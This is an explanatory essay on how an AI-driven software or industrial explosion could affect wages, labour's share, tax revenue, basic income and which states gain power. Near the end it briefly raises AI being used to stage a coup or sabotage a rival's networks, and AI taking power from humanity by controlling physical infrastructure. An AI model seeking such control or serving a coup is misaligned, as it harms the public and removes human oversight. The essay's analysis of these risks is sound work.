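Even without a wage boom, companies will want robots once AI's advice can no longer raise workers' output. Forethought expects people to keep the tasks where they have the greatest advantage until robots do every manual task better than the best human workers.

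### How pay can fall while output soars

Average pay equals total output multiplied by labour's share of it, divided by the number of workers. For an economy of 100 workers, a tenfold rise in output could have any of these results:

| | Output | Labour's share | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $10 million | 60% | $60,000 |
| After, with a moderate fall in the share | $100 million | 10% | $100,000 |
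| After, with a larger fall | $100 million | 6% | $60,000 |
| After, with an extreme fall | $100 million | 3% | $30,000 |

Labour's share of American business output outside farming was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, Black Enterprise reports. Output was not growing fast, so it did little to make up for workers' smaller share. Hourly pay rose by 3% in the year to November while prices rose by 3.7%, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026).

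Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same skills as the existing population, wages return to their original level once there is enough equipment for everyone. If the newcomers have different skills, people can specialise in what they do relatively well, and their total pay rises, although some earn less. This optimistic argument assumes that nothing else is scarce and that equipment for human workers keeps up.

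Owners might instead stop investing in that equipment. If a dollar spent on robots earns more than a dollar spent on lorries and workshops for people, people will have fewer tools and produce less. In one model that Trammell and Korinek describe, equipment has a weight of one third in human work, and robots that become four times as efficient halve wages unless people become twice as productive in the meantime.

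Scarce land and minerals make falling wages more likely, because robots compete with people for these resources as well as for jobs. If robots can do everything a person can, at a fixed rate of exchange, and only the robots improve, wages fall. But wages may still rise if robots are even slightly different from people. If land and minerals earn 5% of income, wages rise as long as the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is below 20, which is very high.

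Pay could also rise for years and then collapse. In the earlier model with an elasticity of 0.5, suppose a tenth of all tasks still need people and machines for the other tasks are unlimited. Everyone then works on that tenth, and pay is a hundred times its original level. Once machines can do those tasks equally well, pay returns to where it started. Trammell and Korinek are more certain of the early rise than of the fall, because present data cannot show what people would earn in an economy where machines can do everything. Rising wages would therefore be poor evidence that pay would stay high.

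Some work may stay valuable because customers want a person to do it. Korinek's examples include childcare, sport, religious services and supervising AI. Similarly, people still spend a lot on horses, though few need one for transport. But if everyone else looked for work as a carer or a musician, competition could keep pay low.

### Taxes on wages and ways to share income

Governments that rely on taxing wages are most at risk if labour's share of income falls before output grows. In the economy in the table, a government that taxed wages at 30% and income from capital at 15% would raise $2.4 million. If labour's share fell to 40% before output grew, revenue would fall to $2.1 million, just as more people needed help. If output then rose tenfold and labour's share fell to 10%, revenue would rise to $16.5 million.

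The same timing problem affects a basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. An extra 10% tax on capital income would pay each of the 100 workers $4,000 a year before the boom and $90,000 a year after it, which is more than they used to earn. The government therefore has to find the money for the first few years, and could perhaps borrow against later growth if lenders expected it.

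Korinek also lists universal basic capital, which would give everyone a stake in companies instead of a payment. A later government might find it harder to take shares away than to cancel a benefit. But the state would have to acquire the shares before they became very expensive, and people who had just lost their jobs might sell them too early. A fund could prevent early sales by paying dividends without letting people sell their shares, but this would give them less control.

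A third approach is to steer technology towards tools that raise the pay of the lowest earners, for example by taxing robots that replace them. Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz find that steering technology this way is worthwhile whenever redistributing income is costly, as it is in practice. Steering becomes less useful as labour matters less to the economy. A robot tax would therefore suit the period of AI-directed manual work better than a world in which machines do nearly everything.

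Governments could tax the profits of an industrial explosion more easily than those of a software explosion. The profits from software might go to a few companies that can move their patents, and perhaps their headquarters, to another country. An industrial explosion would make land, mines and power stations more valuable, and owners cannot move these abroad.

Korinek thinks income would be hardest to share between countries. A country that depends on exporting call-centre and accounting services could lose that business to AI companies abroad, which it would have no right to tax. Nobody has proposed a convincing way to make American voters or Chinese leaders share the gains with it. A country that taxed its robots heavily would also build fewer of them than its rivals, so governments may hesitate to impose such a tax even if it would help their own citizens.

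### Which states gain power

Davidson and colleagues argue that the more physical inputs an explosion needs, the more countries will share in the power it creates. A software explosion needs only existing chips and good algorithms. Most of the chips and most of the leading developers are in the United States, so power could go to one country or even one company. Davidson and colleagues add that the leaders of the winning project could use its AI to stage a coup.

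If progress also needs better chips, the leader has to keep buying from a supply chain that runs through Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Those countries would have indirect power because they could withhold chips or the machines that make them. If progress needs new factories, mines and power stations as well, China and Gulf states such as Saudi Arabia become important because they can expand industry quickly and have fewer rules to slow construction. Authoritarian governments might also be able to make their citizens save more.

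This seems right about who can take part at the start, but the middle case may be less balanced than it looks. A supplier has power only while the buyer cannot do without its product. A leader with a large stock of chips could wait out a short embargo, and its AI might design a substitute for the missing machine. The leader could also threaten the supplier, since Taiwan and the Netherlands depend on the United States for their defence. Suppliers would probably have their best chance to bargain before the explosion begins.

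A government would also have some power over a company on its territory, because it controls the police and can cut off the electricity. That power would be less certain if the company's AI ran the electricity grid or the government's computers.

### Turning a lead in software into a lead in factories

A short lead in software by itself gives a country only a small lead in factories. If factories double every year, a country that starts six months early has about 41% more than an otherwise equal rival.

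The rival may also start with more industry. Suppose it has twice as many factories as the leader, and both double every year. A one-year start only brings the leader level, while a two-year start makes it twice as large. But if the rival approves building sites faster and doubles every nine months, it catches up again after three years. This is how an authoritarian state could lose the race to strong AI and still win the industrial one, a possibility raised in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*

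To keep its lead, the leading state would need its AI to improve its factories as well as start them sooner. If better designs let it double its industrial capacity every six months while an initially equal rival took twelve, it would have four times the rival's capacity after two years. The rival would have a strong reason to steal the designs or the AI itself, and software is much easier to steal than factories. The leader might also use its AI to sabotage the rival's networks, which it could do without building new factories.

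Fast industrial growth could concentrate power even if many countries took part at first. Suppose one country produces a quarter of the world's output and doubles its output every year, while everyone else grows at 3%. It would produce more than the rest of the world after about 20 months. A country that started with a tenth of world output would need a little over three years. Forethought itself warns that a fast industrial explosion could give the leading nation a decisive economic and military advantage, so the broad distribution of power that Davidson and colleagues expect may be temporary.

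The example overstates the speed, since the US economy's first doubling takes about five years in Binder's model. Other countries would have those years to copy the technology, form alliances or go to war. If the leading country expected an attack, it might put its first robots to work on weapons.

The podcast also discusses whether having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year lead in technology. An economy that grows by 2.3% a year doubles in about 30 years. But a country can also have twice its rival's output because it has twice as many people, with no better weapons. The comparison is more convincing if the extra output comes from machines that the rival does not know how to build.

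All of this assumes that people control the machines. Forethought notes that many of the ways AI could take power from humanity depend on it controlling new physical infrastructure, so fast industrial growth could also bring that danger sooner.

Ordinary citizens might lose influence even in the winning country. Governments have had to consider workers partly because workers pay taxes, serve in armies and can strike. If robots do the work and fight the wars, and the state's revenue comes from a few companies, rulers can ignore the public with little risk. Voting rights would still protect people only if whoever commanded the robots respected election results.

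### How long governments would have

The order of the causes also determines how much warning governments get. The times in this table follow from the delays in each loop, and the other columns are inferences from what each loop requires.

| What drives the explosion | Time before large changes | What outsiders could see | What governments could restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months | Very little outside the AI companies | Data centres and the companies that run them |
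| Software and better chips | A year or more | New chips, orders for chipmaking machines | Exports of chips and chipmaking machines |
| Software, chips and new factories | Several years, perhaps more than a decade | Construction sites, mines, rising prices for machinery | Land, permits, trade in minerals and robots |

Labour statistics would come too late for a software explosion. The payroll study published in August 2026 used data up to June, and in December the US Labor Department cut its earlier figures for September and October by 78,000 jobs. In the rapid scenario, software improves a millionfold in about nine months. By the time a government had reliable evidence that programmers were losing their jobs, the explosion might be nearly over. The government would need reports directly from the AI companies and existing laws that let it act on them.

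Even a software explosion would leave governments more time to prepare for job losses, because companies take a while to reorganise their work. A government could pass a law now that raises unemployment benefits, without a new vote, when employment or labour's share of income falls below a fixed level.

An industrial explosion is slower and much easier to see. Satellites can photograph mines and factories, and two governments that agreed to limit robot production could check each other's construction sites. But each year of delay would matter more. If a rival's industry doubled every year, it would grow eightfold while a government spent three years discussing its response.
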